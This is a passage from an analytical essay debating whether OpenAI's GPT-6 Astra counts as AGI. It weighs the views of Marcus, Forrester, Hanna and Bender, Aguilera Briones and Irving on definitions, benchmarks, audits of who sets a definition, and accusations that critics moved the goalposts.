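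He also said that OpenAI had painstakingly written instructions during the year to teach its models the company's way of working, and that some of these now make Astra perform worse. Saved lessons may therefore not always help, because a better model may need different notes from those written for its predecessor.

### Marcus's "no" and Forrester's "yes"

Gary Marcus (2026) called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, a launch-day reaction he labeled very tentative. He welcomed evidence that the model builds explicit symbolic descriptions of the games it plays, an approach he had long recommended. But he denied that success on ARC-AGI-3 proves AGI, and he expected the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

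When Huang made his claim three days later, Marcus replied that it came with "no evidence and no definitions". According to Forrester, he called it an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus is right about the missing definition, but his own verdict rested partly on a prediction, because skeptics had not had early access to the model. Astra's later score of about 21 percent on freelance projects supports that prediction.

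His count of completed tasks was less secure. One of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage is to translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and within days OpenAI disclosed that Astra had done this for the Navier–Stokes proof. One proof doesn't complete the task, which covers proofs in general, but it is the kind of work the task requires.

Marcus also makes a broader objection with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that claims of AGI confuse high, often gameable benchmark scores with real-world flexibility, which they consider central to the historical meaning of AGI. The objection is strong against a claim based on benchmarks alone. But to reject a particular model as AGI, critics also need to show where its flexibility fails, and their argument would be more useful if they named a result that would change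 their minds.

The technology advisory firm Forrester reached the opposite verdict using its own definition. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. Forrester now places Astra at the first stage but calls it "just barely competent".

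Its reasons differ for each of the three abilities. Astra clearly builds tools, because it wrote its own software libraries during the ARC games. Astra also learns, but only within a single session and with help from OpenAI's harness. It is weakest at collaboration. Current models can ask questions to clarify a goal, but they do so unreliably, and they don't adapt to someone's preferences over months as a colleague would.

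Forrester's own description of the first stage also requires a system to carry out interrelated tasks over several days, but the firm offers no evidence that Astra does so. Much of the firm's case comes from one set of games.

Forrester's definition of AGI requires a system to act across domains, but a system can reach its first stage, "Competent AGI", by working within a specific domain under close supervision. A system at that stage may therefore not meet Forrester's own definition. The label is useful for telling clients that the technology has changed, but it is weak evidence that Astra is general.

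### A term that serves its promoters

These verdicts may conflict because "AGI" was never meant to be tested. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mainly serve the financial interests of the people trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe movement. In their view, "AGI" is supposed to evoke awesome power, as "AI" did before marketers overused it.

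Hanna and Bender object to what the term "AGI" lets people justify. It suggests that a program good at predicting words could also run scientific research or fill gaps in social services. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also argue that promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate, a huge data center project, and a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.

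Much of what happened in September fits their account. The most confident claim came from Huang, whose company sold the chips. TechSpot (2026) compares it with his earlier declaration that AGI had arrived and describes both as sounding like attempts to sell more chips. If AGI had already arrived the first time, it is hard to see what threshold Astra crossed.

Brockman made his claim after OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had stopped depending on AGI. That timing also fits Siegler's conclusion that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI loses nothing by using it.

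Other events don't fit as well. A marketing term would have been most useful in OpenAI's launch posts, but they listed benchmark results, and The Next Web reports that the company's official account did not use the word AGI. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. ARC Prize could have drawn attention to its test by announcing that it had detected AGI, but told reporters that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", according to ACS.

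Hanna and Bender are also only partly right that the term "AGI" is vague. Huang's post used it vaguely, but the AGI score specifies how many words a system must remember after two days. A better version of their complaint is that "AGI" has several fairly precise meanings, and a promoter can switch between them or use the term without specifying any.

Evaluators could test Hanna and Bender's argument by asking companies in advance which result would make them withdraw a claim of AGI. The argument would gain support if companies refused to answer, or if their claims followed fundraising and product launches regardless of the results. It would lose support if a company published a threshold, missed it and admitted that its model was not AGI.

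### Auditing a definition before using it

Aguilera Briones also thinks interests shape the definitions, but proposes to examine them instead of abandoning the term. The paper groups definitions by the achievement they require: performing tasks, replacing labor, reaching a level on a scale of capabilities, matching a human psychological profile, or learning efficiently. A sixth position is that no yes-or-no verdict should be given.

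One of the framework's two parts scores a definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute. The scores are ordinal, so they rank definitions without measuring the distance between them. The scoring is meant to expose choices that a definition leaves unstated, such as which people it uses for comparison and under what conditions.

The other part is a governance audit, which examines who wrote the definition, who benefits from it, who may revise it, who certifies the result and whether outsiders can verify that result. Aguilera Briones compares a company's definition of AGI to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a standard may be technically sound, but the public still has reason to distrust it.

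Forrester's definition is a good one to audit because it produced the clearest "yes".

| Audit question | Forrester's "competent AGI" |
|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | Forrester |
| Who benefits? | Forrester, which offers its clients the full report and guidance sessions |
| Who certifies the result? | Forrester |
| Can outsiders verify it? | Partly: ARC Prize measured the game scores, but collaboration has no stated pass mark |
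| Who may revise it? | Forrester |

The definition also doesn't specify how close "close supervision" is or how broad a "specific domain" must be. The scoring is meant to expose choices like these, and two evaluators could make them differently and disagree about Astra. In the definition's favor, Forrester published it 13 months before the verdict and could not have fitted it to Astra's results. The audit shows how much the verdict depends on Forrester's judgment, but it doesn't prove the verdict wrong.

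Aguilera Briones applied the framework to the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on capability levels, psychological profiles or learning efficiency. Under the economic definitions, the result was inconclusive because there was too little evidence about AI replacing labor.

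Astra has improved the evidence on learning efficiency, but the economic evidence is still mixed. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to add staff. It also reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than expected. Huxiu published these figures a week after Astra's release, so they can't measure Astra's effect on jobs.

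One person chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, which is a serious weakness in the framework that Aguilera Briones acknowledges. If independent evaluators gave the same definition very different scores, the framework would only add another dispute.

The diagnosis behind the framework is more convincing. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early leading model, critics largely agreed about what the model could do but not about whether it counted. The same happened with Astra. OpenAI and ARC Prize accept both ARC-AGI-3 scores, but OpenAI put only the higher one in its launch table, while ARC Prize wants a future AGI to solve the games with the standard harness. More results from the same games would not settle which harness is right.

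Huxiu argues instead that the disagreement proves AGI has not arrived, because the dispute would disappear if a system had crossed the threshold. This doesn't follow when people have different thresholds in mind. A system could meet the charter's economic standard while critics still rejected it for lacking lasting memory. The argument does work for a system that meets every serious definition, so the continuing dispute is good evidence that Astra doesn't meet them all.

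The framework is intended for institutions that have to use someone else's definition. Aguilera Briones calls a country's ability to challenge, certify and revise a threshold it has imported "definitional sovereignty". Huxiu raises a similar concern about China, whose models are catching up quickly although its developers have had no part in defining AGI. A government that tied a law to "AGI" without definitional sovereignty would let a foreign company decide when the law applied.

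This reading would gain support if people who agreed on all of Astra's results disagreed about whether it was AGI, then agreed once they adopted the same definition. It would lose support if people kept changing their minds in response to new results without changing their definitions.

### Clear from afar, vague on arrival

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to a region that looks clear from a distance but vague up close. On this view, the term worked well while every system was far from human ability, because nobody needed to know exactly where the border was. People disagree about Astra because it is close enough for the border to matter.

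Brockman's experience fits the comparison to a wide border. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had originally expected a point in time that everyone would recognize as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all", and he guessed that the threshold lay somewhere among three successive models. OpenAI's executives also disagree about where they stand. According to Huxiu, one expected AGI by the end of the year, another put progress at 80 percent, and Brockman called AGI a spiritual concept.

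Vagueness explains disagreement well when people share a definition and the system is near its threshold. If AGI meant a time horizon of about a working day, reasonable people could disagree about a model that managed seven hours. Astra, however, is well past the human baseline on the ARC games and may score zero on remembering a story two days later. Examining the threshold more closely won't settle how much each of those results should count.

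Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Someone who cares mainly about generality may think AI reached AGI years ago, while someone who cares about ability may think it still hasn't.

A survey could help determine whether people disagree because the border of AGI is vague or because they hold rival definitions. Researchers would show the same panel each new model's results, without naming the model, and ask whether it was AGI. If the share answering "yes" rose gradually and most members changed their minds within a few generations, that would support Irving's comparison. If the panel split into two groups that kept disagreeing as the models improved, rival definitions would be the better explanation.

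### Checking whether the goalposts moved

Others complain that critics raised the standard after AI met it. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance, including those in chess, Go and chatbots. Forrester makes this charge about Astra, accusing independent critics of moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. It names Marcus, who helped develop *A Definition of AGI* but answered Huang by citing the ten tasks in his bet.

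The dates don't support the charge against Marcus. He and Brundage published their list in December 2024, ten months before *A Definition of AGI* and almost two years before Astra. Both standards he moved between existed before the model, and nobody had shown that Astra met either. Forrester has a better point about the list's difficulty, because almost nobody could do several of the tasks.

ARC Prize did not change its standard either, since it had warned in advance that a top score would not prove AGI. It keeps replacing its tests as models master them, but its definition of AGI has stayed the same.

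The Turing test is a stronger example of a moved goalpost, since language models have now passed it and few people accept the result as proof of AGI. But most of those who reject the result never promised to accept a pass as proof. Running the test also revealed a flaw, which is that interrogators spent most of their games making small talk. Revising a test after finding such a flaw is fair if the flaw would matter whichever system had passed.

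Some current standards are higher than any human could meet. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than people, have read far less, and learn and reason much better. Agüera y Arcas says that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence. Ben Goertzel's objection to Astra is closer to the human level. He has used it and finds that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

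Critics have raised the bar for AGI, but standards have also moved down. OpenAI's charter set an economic standard, yet its president welcomed the AGI era without showing that Astra met that standard.

Proving that a particular critic moved the goalposts would require a written statement from the critic that passing some test would be enough for AGI, a system that passed it, and a new condition the critic added afterwards. Marcus's bet will provide a partial check, because its terms were public before Astra existed. If AI achieves the eight successes he accepted as strong evidence of generality and he then demands the other two, he will have moved the goalposts.
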